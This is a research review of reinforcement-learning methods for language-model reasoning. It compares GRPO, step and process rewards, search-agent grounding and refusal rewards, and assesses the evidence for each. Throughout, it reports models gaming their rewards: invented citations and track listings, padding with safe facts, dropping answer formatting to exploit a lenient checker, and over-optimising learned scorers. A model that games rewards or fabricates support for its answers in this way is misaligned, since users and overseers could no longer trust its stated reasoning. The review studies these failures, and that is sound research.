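The six-point gain comes from comparing the worst of three GRPO runs with the best of three ROAR runs. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain over three seeds was 1.4 points, and one seed again showed a small loss. The evidence that ROAR improves accuracy is therefore weak.

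The evidence on reasoning is somewhat better. On 100 problems that every 1.5B model in the comparison had solved, blind annotation found spurious reasoning behind 18% of ROAR's answers, 32% of GRPO's and 27% of GRPO-CARE's. When GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the same traces, the rates were 35% for ROAR and 42% for GRPO, which halved the gap to seven points. Annotators also found a seven-point gap at 4B, with 29% for ROAR and 36% for GRPO. ROAR had less spurious reasoning than GRPO each time, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. These audits compare trained models with one another, so they don't show how GRPO changed the reasoning of the model it started from.

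### When a group agrees on an error

A bad trace can also get a higher agreement score than a better one. One question asked for the price of barley in a small country that trades freely at a world price of $1. At that price the country demands three bushels and produces one, so it imports two. A trace that called those two bushels exports had an agreement score of 0.788, while one that correctly called them imports scored only 0.671. Both gave the right price, which doesn't depend on the direction of trade.

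The effect on training can be large when every answer is correct. Suppose six rollouts all reduce 16/64 to 1/4, five by crossing out the sixes and one by dividing by 16. Suppose also that two traces have a similarity of 0.8 if they use the same method and 0.6 if they don't. Each flawed trace then has an agreement score of 0.76, and the sound one has 0.6. The rewards are otherwise equal, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each flawed trace gets an advantage of +0.45 and the sound one gets −2.24. Plain GRPO would make no update here. If five traces were sound and one was flawed, the same arithmetic would strongly discourage the flawed one.

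*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that when a model is trained without an answer key, rewarding it for matching the group's most common answer pushes it towards the answer it already gives most often, even when that answer is wrong. ROAR avoids this problem for answers by checking them, but it has no such check on the reasoning.

Whether a shared error does lasting damage may depend on how often it recurs. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) found that majority-vote errors mostly cancel because they are unrelated from one problem to the next. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct-or-incorrect labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. If reasoning errors behave similarly, confusing imports with exports in one barley problem should do little harm. The greater risk is a recurring habit that,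 unlike crossing out digits, seldom leads to a wrong answer. One example is dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero. Failing to check such conditions was the most common flaw in the solutions Mang and colleagues examined.

### Are traces records of reasoning at all?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop reading traces as reasoning. They accept that writing a trace helps a model answer, but think the text may resemble human working only because models learned from human writing. They add that an answer reward gives a model no reason to keep the resemblance. They also describe an experiment in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. They advise basing trust on checking the solution itself.

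Much of the evidence for this position comes from one research group. Subbarao Kambhampati is also an author of the GSM8K and iGSM studies, and other authors of the position paper ran the maze experiment in which models trained on unrelated traces still found correct paths. The iGSM study repeated that idea with word problems, and its results support only part of the argument:

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 15 operations (%) | Accuracy, 23 operations (%) |
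|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The model trained with 10% scrambling never wrote a valid trace, yet it did as well as the model trained on correct ones. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid derivation. But traces from other problems were worse than no trace on the easier problems and no better on the hardest, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Relevant content mattered, especially as problems required more steps.

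Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces don't need to be meaningful if the goal is better performance. The rubric experiment is evidence against that as a general rule, because rewarding sound reasoning produced more correct answers than rewarding only final answers did. However, the rubrics came from Gemini, a much stronger model, and Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the benefit of the rubric format from that of Gemini's knowledge.

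Rubric rewards made miracle steps much rarer, and ROAR's correct answers had fewer unresolved errors than GRPO's, which partly supports the opposing view that training can remove the errors. But neither method came close to eliminating flawed solutions, and a cleaner solution may not mean that the model finds its answer differently. A model could still recall that the answer is 73 and write a better derivation for it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR improved models' behaviour by changing what they output, without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

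How much flawed steps matter depends on what the trace is for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer with flawed steps counts as a reward error only if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning. A student who wants a worked solution needs each step to be valid and can check that from the text, however the model found the answer. Someone who reads a trace to learn why a model chose an answer needs evidence that the steps influenced it, which even a flawless derivation can't provide.

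## Answering from documents: steps the evidence does not support

Unlike a mathematics solution, a factual claim can't be checked from the text alone and must be compared with a source. Search agents, which are models that look things up before they answer, have their sources alongside the trace. Researchers can therefore test grounding by comparing what the model wrote with the passages it retrieved, as they did with photographs.

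In Search-R1, a widely used agent, the model writes some reasoning and then a search query. A retriever finds the best-matching passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the context. The model then writes more reasoning and either searches again or answers. Training skips the retrieved tokens because the model didn't write them, and the reward depends only on whether the answer matches the reference.

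### One question, four rollouts

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. The question is which song on the rapper Coolio's greatest-hits album *Fantastic Voyage* samples a Stevie Wonder song. The passage about the album names one track, "Aw Here It Goes", and says the other songs come from three earlier albums, including *Gangsta's Paradise*. Another passage says the song "Gangsta's Paradise" samples Wonder's "Pastime Paradise".

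The expected answer is "Gangsta's Paradise", which a model may well remember from pretraining. Suppose a search agent produces these four invented rollouts:

| Rollout | What the trace does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads both passages and infers that the song probably came from the album of the same name | Gangsta's Paradise | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Recalls the song, searches once and ignores the results | Gangsta's Paradise | 1 | +0.58 |
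| C | Claims that the album passage lists the song, which it doesn't | Gangsta's Paradise | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Reads both passages and notes that neither places the song on the album | I don't know | 0 | −1.73 |

GRPO reinforces the remembered answer and the invented track listing as strongly as the sensible inference, and discourages the most cautious reading of the evidence.

Models can answer many such questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions meant for search agents. A DeepSeek model answered 36.7% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%. An agent that does search may still do so mainly to confirm a guess, which *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) calls prior-driven reasoning.

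### Does each step follow from the last?

A team mostly at Amazon, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured three links in the loop:

- *Think-Search*: does the query follow from the thinking just before it?
- *Information-Think*: does the thinking after a search use the retrieved passages?
- *Think-Answer*: does the final answer follow from the last block of thinking?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer's text appeared in the last block of thinking. The team scored published models trained with outcome rewards, including Search-R1 and a similar agent, ReSearch. Search-R1's developers trained the versions scored here with PPO, not GRPO. The scores below are percentages. Natural Questions mostly has simpler questions than HotpotQA.

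| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Think-Search | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search-R1 | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Natural Questions | Search-R1 with format reward | 48.8 | 90.6 | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| Natural Questions | ReSearch | 39.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
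| HotpotQA | ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |

The standard models were weakest at using what they had retrieved. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, Search-R1 found a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. It then wrote that there was no information about her husband and repeated the search word for word. It eventually answered "partner", which in that passage describes her son.

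The version with a format reward was just as accurate but much worse on two of the links. It often issued one query after another, without discussing the retrieved passages, until it ran out of turns. In one trace it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

Even the higher scores may be inflated. For Information-Think, the judge is instructed to check only whether the model considers the passages in its thinking, so rollout C could pass despite misreporting one. Rollout B would pass Think-Answer if the model wrote down the song it remembered.

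Because Xu and colleagues scored only finished models, their results show that grounding was poor after outcome training, not that training lowered it.

### Rewarding the links

Their remedy, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the exact-match reward:

$$R = R_{\text{match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{information-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

The training reward leaves out Think-Search because the models already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, scores Information-Think. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. Training uses only the answer reward for the first epoch (one pass through the data), then phases in the other reward terms over half an epoch.

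They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with Search-R1's settings. Averages over seven benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Reward | Accuracy | Information-Think | Think-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and both links | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Answer and Information-Think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and Information-Think from the first step | 43.3 | 76.6 | not given |

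Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding faithful reasoning doesn't require giving up accuracy, but the last row suggests some tension between the two. Rewarding the link from the start produced the best Information-Think score and almost no gain in accuracy. It is also unclear whether better use of the passages caused the accuracy gains in the other rows. With the Information-Think reward, accuracy rose most on the 2Wiki benchmark, from 38.1% to 42.3%, but the Information-Think score there rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. The model that supplied the Information-Think reward also graded the results, so part of that improvement could come from learning what that model scores highly.

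### Citations before and after outcome training

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did measure a starting point. Their agent answers medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a knowledge graph and research abstracts, then lists the evidence for its answer with a citation for each claim. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct, well-supported examples from a stronger model, then applied GRPO. GPT-5.5 judged the fabrication rate, the share of claims that have no citation or that the cited text doesn't support.

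| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Then GRPO, answer reward only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Then GRPO, reward for supported claims | 75.1 | 4.7 |

Here, rewarding only final answers made grounding worse while accuracy rose. It undid part of the careful citing that the model had learned in the supervised stage.

In the last row, a correct answer earns credit only if every claim passes a check against its own citations. If any claim fails, the agent receives a penalty instead. The check applies to each claim separately because averaging would let several good citations make up for an invented one. A smaller penalty for each search discourages the agent from collecting citations until one happens to fit.

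### Small models and a second attempt from the last good step

Two methods from 2026 share the name FaithRL. Both give the model its documents at the outset, so neither involves searching. The one in Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, is for models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the trace with the documents, and the reward differs within a single response:

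- If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1.
- If the answer is right, the answer's tokens get +1, and each sentence of the trace gets +1 if the documents support it and −1 if they don't.

When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the trainer also cuts the trace just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Suppose the original rollout earns −1 and the new one earns +1. Training discourages the old continuation and reinforces the new one. The rewards cancel for the opening that both rollouts share, so training no longer penalizes a correct opening for a later mistake.

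A model can exploit the sentence reward by repeating safe facts. One model, asked which of two films had the older director, kept restating who directed each film and never compared the directors' birth dates. The method therefore penalizes sentences that closely resemble earlier ones, which serves much the same purpose as the novelty reward for logic puzzles.

Nie and colleagues compared FaithRL with answer-only GRPO and with FSPO, an earlier method that rewards the average quality of the steps. They trained on 8,000 questions and tested on five benchmarks. Each cell below gives accuracy (word overlap with the reference answer), then the percentage of *answers* that the documents support:

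| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 / 66.2 | 38.7 / 77.3 | 54.2 / 69.5 | 62.3 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2 / 81.3 | 63.7 / 80.0 | 61.5 / 81.7 | 65.1 / 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3 / 90.1 | 69.9 / 81.8 | 69.5 / 90.2 | 73.7 / 91.5 |

FaithRL did best on both measures for every model. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's traces fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when the answer was correct and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. Without resampling, the share of supported answers was 67.2%, about the same as before training.

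Nie and colleagues also report that GRPO made the DeepSeek model's traces less faithful during training on the same benchmark, even as its answers became more faithful. The measured decline was probably small. They counted a trace as faithful only if it had no unsupported sentences, and just 6% of the untrained model's traces passed, so the rate could fall by at most six percentage points. The rate also depends heavily on the length of the traces. If each sentence has a 20% chance of being unsupported, about 11% of ten-sentence traces will pass, but only about 1% of twenty-sentence ones.

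Unsupported steps can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions that targeted such steps, and the untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. They kept only the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so the result shows that these steps can lead to unsupported answers but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

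### Rewarding "I don't know"

When the documents don't contain the answer, a guess with any chance of being right still has a higher expected reward than a refusal if the reward is exact-match and gives no credit for refusing. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The refusal rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps. But the untrained model didn't assess evidence carefully either. The models they tested refused only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

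Gui and colleagues designed the other FaithRL, subtitled *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, to balance answering against refusing. Let $x_0$ be the share of questions the model gets right before training and $y_0$ the share it gets wrong. A correct response earns $+y_0$, a wrong answer earns $-x_0$, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. When the documents lack the answer, refusing is the correct response. On an answerable question, if the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering beats refusing when

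$$p\,y_0 - (1-p)\,x_0 > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

On MuSiQue, the training benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly before training. At those rates, the reward favors answering only when the model's confidence is at least 78%. Llama-3.1-8B made more mistakes, so its threshold is lower, at 62%. The reward thus pushes a weaker model to attempt more questions and a stronger one to avoid errors.

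Suppose a group of eight rollouts for an answerable question has two correct answers, three refusals and three wrong answers. The table shows the advantages under three rewards, including TruthRL, an earlier method that gives +1, 0 and −1:

| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| TruthRL | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| FaithRL, with Qwen's rates | +1.06 | +0.56 | −1.27 |

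The difference between TruthRL and FaithRL appears only in groups that contain correct answers, refusals and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues prove that if a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Their own method omits that division.

FaithRL also filters credit step by step, using Llama-3.3-70B to check whether each step uses the specific facts needed for the answer. Only supported steps receive credit when a rollout's advantage is positive, and only unsupported steps receive blame when it is negative. Rollout C's invented track listing would receive no credit, even though the rollout's answer was right.

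Gui and colleagues tested on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. "Correct" includes justified refusals, and the remaining responses are unjustified refusals:

| Method | Llama correct (%) | Llama wrong (%) | Qwen correct (%) | Qwen wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.3 | 30.4 | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 82.8 | 14.4 |
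| TruthRL | 81.2 | 13.1 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 82.4 | 7.3 |

The GRPO baseline here also rewarded justified refusals, which the training in *EchoSpec* did not. With Qwen, most of FaithRL's reduction in wrong answers came from the new outcome reward, which lowered the rate to 8.8% without filtering any steps.

The averages obscure a drop in correct answers on MuSiQue's answerable questions, where Qwen got 65.9% right after GRPO but 54.2% after FaithRL. Wrong answers also fell, from 23.5% to 9.1%, while refusals rose from about 11% to 37%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

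During Qwen's training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% with FaithRL but did not improve meaningfully with GRPO or TruthRL. In this study, then, grounding stayed low under outcome training but did not get worse. The checker also rejects plans, restatements and true but irrelevant facts, so the starting figure doesn't mean that half the steps were false.

The Coolio question shows how hard such checking can be. The FaithRL model answered "Gangsta's Paradise", but its last step treated the album title in the passage as the song title and concluded that the song was on the greatest-hits album. The GRPO model's trace correctly noted that no passage placed the song on that album, and its answer was "I don't know". Gui and colleagues present this as a success for FaithRL and count every step in the FaithRL trace as valid.

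## Process rewards at equal compute: what rewarding steps costs and gains

Most of the remedies described so far need something besides an answer check, such as a theorem prover, a rubric or a large model that reads each trace. Using them takes computing time that could have gone into longer training with ordinary GRPO. Few studies of process rewards count that time. Singh and colleagues counted it, and in their experiments ordinary GRPO usually reached higher accuracy for the same computation.

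### From human labels to sampled ones

Researchers compared rewarding answers with rewarding steps before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Annotators marked the first serious mistake in sampled solutions, and the team used 1,560 of these labelled solutions to train a process reward model (PRM), which estimates whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right. For reinforcement learning, they used expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best of its own solutions.

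In each row below, a reward model picked the final solution from 96 samples:

| Training | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt, then answer rewards | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| The same fine-tuning, then answer rewards | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| The same fine-tuning, then PRM rewards | 12.9 | 3.8 |

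Uesato and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 12.4% and 3.8%. But those two models also had different starting points, and with the same fine-tuning, answer rewards did as well as PRM rewards. Using a reward model to pick the solutions also affected the results. When a majority vote picked them instead, the faulty share in the third row was 12.1%. All these rates are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators reported it, and 22.8% if one report was enough.

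In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human step labels for solutions to MATH problems. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels was better at picking correct solutions from many samples than a reward model trained on final answers. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the annotators with a model that finishes each partial solution several times, and it labels the latest step by whether those attempts reach the right answer.

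DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) before choosing answer rewards for R1, and the first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives three reasons for dropping them. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, a policy will learn to exploit a learned scorer, so the developer has to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, but their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

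### Credit for progress toward the answer

Sampling can also supply the reward directly, without a PRM. To compute a *Monte-Carlo reward*, the trainer cuts a rollout into segments and has the current policy write several continuations from each cut. The value of a prefix is the share of its continuations that end in the right answer, and each segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end:

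$$w_s = V_s - V_{s-1}$$

Here is a rollout with three segments and four continuations per cut:

| Point in the rollout | Continuations that succeed | Value | Credit for the segment just written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | |
| After segment 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| After segment 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| After segment 3, which gives the right answer | | 1.00 | +0.75 |

The credits add up to 0.50, the final value minus the starting one. Singh and colleagues add each segment's credit to the rollout's ordinary advantage. If half the group is correct, that advantage is +1, and the three segments get +1.25, +0.50 and +1.75. Training still reinforces the second segment, but less than the other two.

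The value measures how likely this policy is to reach the right answer from this point, not whether the steps so far are valid. For example, the model that solved its equation and got −827 then wrote 73, the correct answer. Few continuations from −827 would succeed, but almost all would after it wrote 73, so the unsupported jump would receive the most credit of any step in the solution. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would also receive credit, because it leaves the correct value, 1/4. A valid step can lose credit if it leads into a calculation that the model usually gets wrong.

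The Monte-Carlo reward also has the same target as the answer reward. Singh and colleagues point out that, for any one question, it raises the probability of a correct answer in expectation. It can identify more precisely which part of a rollout helped, but it does not favor a sound derivation over a shortcut that succeeds equally often.

Progress and validity often coincide. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. The agreement should hold where invalid steps seldom lead to right answers, but in those cases an ordinary outcome reward also favors sound reasoning.

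### The price of the continuations

In their November 2026 study, Singh and colleagues did 1,668 training runs on six small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested step rewards on the four Qwen models among them. They fixed the hypotheses and main comparisons of each experiment in advance. They gave every method the same compute budget, measured in both generated tokens and GPU time.

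The paper's main Monte-Carlo reward cuts each response at five points and samples four continuations from each, or 20 per response. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average half as long as a full response, so the 20 use as many tokens as ten full responses. Continuations then make up ten-elevenths of all generated tokens, or 91%, which matches the paper's measurement. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B received 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward and 584 with ordinary GRPO.

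The table shows accuracy on held-out MATH problems with the Monte-Carlo reward minus accuracy with ordinary GRPO. The last two rows come from separate experiments that allowed longer responses.

| What the two methods had in common | Response limit (tokens) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | 380 | +1.5 |
| Generated tokens | 380 | −14.3 |
| Training time, stopping when the Monte-Carlo run used up its tokens | 380 | −7.8 |
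| Generated tokens | 768 | −6.6 |
| Training time, stopping when the GRPO run used up its tokens | 768 | −3.3 |

The Monte-Carlo reward made each update slightly more useful, but not nearly enough to make up for having so few updates. The gap is smaller when measured in training time, because the trainer only generates and scores the continuations, which a GPU can do in large batches, and doesn't train on them.

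The 14.3-point figure is also partly due to the 380-token limit. At the start, that limit cut off 73% of responses, so in every run the model had to learn to finish in time, and it had less chance to do so with a method that made only 50 updates. A 768-token limit cut off only 20%.

Versions with less computational overhead trailed GRPO by less. With one continuation per cut, the gap was 6.8 points at equal tokens. With 768-token responses and as much training time as GRPO, it was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Singh and colleagues also tried a critic, a simple model that predicts each prefix's value from the policy's internal activity and needs no continuations. One version led GRPO by 0.7 points at equal tokens, but it trailed by 0.7 points at equal training time because fitting the critic took time.

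Another way to divide credit is to estimate how much each token influences the final answer and move credit toward the influential ones. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. They report that a version needing a single backward pass clearly beat GRPO on accuracy with almost no extra compute. But influence isn't validity either, since a miracle step can strongly influence the answer.

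The weight on the step reward also matters. In a separate experiment that did not account for compute, a small weight changed accuracy by at most three points compared with GRPO, while a large one lowered it by 12.4 points. Throughout that decline, the step reward's update still pointed almost exactly in the direction that would raise accuracy, according to an independent estimate. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy over-optimised the reward.

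For comparison, they used a low-compute prediction of difficulty to pick questions that the model would get right about half the time. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another for the same number of tokens. Even that gain was modest, since ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same accuracy.

These results don't rule out a benefit from step rewards in other settings. The models were small, the problems all had numerical answers, and the more elaborate step rewards were adaptations of published methods. One of those methods, VinePPO, samples nine continuations at every reasoning step. Its developers reported that it beat GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time PPO took.

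More importantly, Singh and colleagues measured only accuracy and didn't grade the traces, so we can't tell from their study whether any of these rewards made the reasoning sounder. A developer who wants valid derivations might well give up three points of accuracy to get them, but would need evidence that the reward produces them, and it isn't obvious how a Monte-Carlo reward would.

### A frozen PRM and a lenient checker

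A PRM avoids most of the sampling because it scores a trace in one pass instead of requiring 20 completions. Singh and colleagues tested one in a three-seed pilot, using a form of GRPO adapted from *DeepSeekMath*. The PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, stayed frozen during training, and its step scores replaced the answer check. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO. It was still only 4.0% when they added the answer reward back.

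The collapsed policy had almost entirely stopped putting its answers in the LaTeX box that the checker looks for. That alone probably doesn't explain the score, because the study's default checker accepted the last number in a response when it found no box. The same PRM did no harm when the team used it only as a baseline to subtract from the answer reward, and accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary GRPO.

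Because the fallback to the last number let unboxed answers earn the full reward, some runs gradually stopped boxing their answers, even without a PRM. Singh and colleagues count a model as having drifted when the default checker scores it at least ten points higher than a strict checker that requires the box. In the worst case, with a doubled learning rate, ordinary GRPO had drifted in 49 of 408 evaluations.

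This drift can distort comparisons. In twelve ordinary GRPO runs of Qwen3-4B on the hardest MATH problems, average accuracy by the strict checker was 52.0% after training with the lenient reward and 63.1% with the strict one. Nearly all of the difference came from two runs that had drifted. Across reruns of drifting set-ups with the strict reward, the drift disappeared and accuracy by the default checker did not fall. The mixing of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's traces was a similar case.

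### Three studies that found benefits

*Matching the reference solution.* Palandye and colleagues, who found fewer well-formed traces after answer-only training in a small GSM8K experiment, also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several mixtures of answer and step rewards. GSM8K includes written solutions, so their program could compare the intermediate results in a trace with those in the reference. The step reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. This method requires a written solution for every problem, but no extra model or continuations.

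| Weight on steps | Accuracy (%) | Well-formed traces (%) | Matching steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.1 | 56 | 79 |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.8 | 40 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | not given | not given |
| 0.5 | 57.4 | not given | not given |
| 0.9 | 61.1 | 60 | 84 |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7 | 22 | 64 |

The accuracy figures come from all 1,319 test questions, and the ten-point advantage of step rewards over answer rewards is large. The trace figures again cover only 45 questions. The run with mostly step rewards had 27 well-formed traces, and the steps-only run had 10. According to the paper's abstract, steps-only training produced more valid steps, but its table shows the opposite.

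The last column is also strange. The model trained only to match reference steps matched a smaller share of them than the untrained model did. Its traces were much too long, which may be part of the reason, but each setting was run only once, so the numbers may be unreliable. They are only weak evidence that a little answer reward keeps step rewards from producing padding.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when every rollout in a group is wrong, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO, so the PRM can't override the answer check.

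In an all-wrong group, each step's reward is the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps:

$$c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_S$$

where $S$ is the number of steps. The trainer then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. The sum is meant to credit steps that lead to good continuations, but it also favors early steps and long traces. Suppose one trace has two steps that score 0.9 each, and the only other trace has four steps that score 0.5 each. The better trace's steps get advantages of +0.98 and −0.73. The first step of the weaker trace gets +1.36, the highest of all.

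Agrawal and colleagues report relative accuracy gains, averaged across six benchmarks, of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. The AMC competition problems account for more than two-thirds of the smaller model's 3-point gain.

Much of VeriGate's benefit seems to come from the gate itself. When a PRM score for the whole trace replaced the answer check, the smaller model's average fell to about 10%. When the same score applied only to all-wrong groups, the average was 26.7%, close to VeriGate's result. Replacing the answer check hurt the larger model far less.

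The evidence on reasoning is weaker. On a set of hard problems, training on whole-trace PRM scores quickly raised those scores but barely changed accuracy. The wrong solutions that scored highly tended to be long and neatly laid out. A second PRM, not used in that training, gave those traces an average score of 0.03 and VeriGate's traces 0.14. This is good evidence that VeriGate exploits its PRM less than training on whole-trace scores does. But there is no score for ordinary GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show that VeriGate produces better reasoning than answer rewards do. VeriGate also can't correct a flawed trace that ends in the right answer, because it is designed to apply the usual update to every group that contains a right answer.

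Agrawal and colleagues don't report how much compute this takes. It is probably well below what sampled continuations require, but not negligible. After one epoch of GRPO on MATH, about 40% of questions still produced groups with only wrong answers, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM would have to process each of those groups.

In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues score every rollout with a process reward model (PRM) and combine its scores with rewards for accuracy and format into one score for the whole trace. Their PRM has only 1.5 billion parameters. Training a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on about 11,000 problems took a day on four consumer GPUs and cost an estimated $38.

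| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | PRM score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Before training | 28.7 | 0.24 | 11,815 |
| AIME 2024 | After Step-GRPO | 36.7 | 0.31 | 2,779 |
| AMC 2023 | Before training | 71.5 | 0.45 | 7,906 |
| AMC 2023 | After Step-GRPO | 76.5 | 0.49 | 3,146 |

The shorter traces are a clear gain because every later use of the model takes less compute. Whether the reasoning improved is less clear. The only measure of quality is a PRM score, and the paper names no PRM other than the one used in training. L1-Max, a model that other researchers trained to give short responses, received a PRM score of 0.54 on the AMC problems without any PRM reward in training, so shorter traces may score higher regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

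The formula that combines the step scores also gives faulty steps very little weight. It computes a weighted average, then divides by a factor that grows with the number of steps. An attention mechanism sets the weights, giving more to early steps and to steps with high scores. With the published settings, a trace whose three steps all score 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.52. If the middle step's score drops to 0.1, the reward is still about 0.51. A plain average would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.63.

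The frozen PRM collapsed in the pilot by Singh and colleagues, but VeriGate and Step-GRPO did not, so collapse is not inevitable. Still, all three studies with positive results give much better evidence about accuracy or length than about valid reasoning, and none of them gave ordinary GRPO the same computing budget.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

PRMs and language-model judges are also trained models, and developers often train them on outcomes. For instance, a judge that compares two responses may earn a reward for choosing the one people preferred. Such judges increasingly write out their reasons before giving a verdict, but with only two possible verdicts, they can easily reach the right one with bad reasons.

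In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models very seldom reached a correct answer on MATH-500 through an invalid process, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models had to choose between two responses, they often picked the right one but gave a flawed critique. The paper attributes the low rate of such cases in mathematics to the large number of possible answers.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (ACL 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the problem in judges. They took comparisons for which human experts had explained their preferences and split each explanation into specific reasons. A language model then matched the judge's reasons with the human ones, using each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human reasons that the judge also gave.

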